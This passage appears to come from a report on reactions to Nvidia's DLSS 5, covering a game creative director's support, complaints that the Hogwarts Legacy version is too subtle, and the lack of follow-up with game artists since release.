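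T3 found the creative director of Kingdom Come: Deliverance II most persuasive. He said DLSS 5 would let the studio render characters in armor much more accurately, though he also had doubts about how much performance it takes. His support is notable because he makes games, but he was already positive in March, so he hadn't changed his mind.

The subtle version in Hogwarts Legacy drew the opposite complaint in November. Creative Bloq quotes a commenter who thought Nvidia had weakened the effect because people complained too much. A studio that turns the effect down to protect its characters can't easily satisfy players who want to see a difference.

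No outlet appears to have gone back to Ortiz, York or Santagata since the release, or surveyed game artists about the finished version. The softer tone since March therefore comes mostly from technology reporters, and it's unclear how many artists share it.
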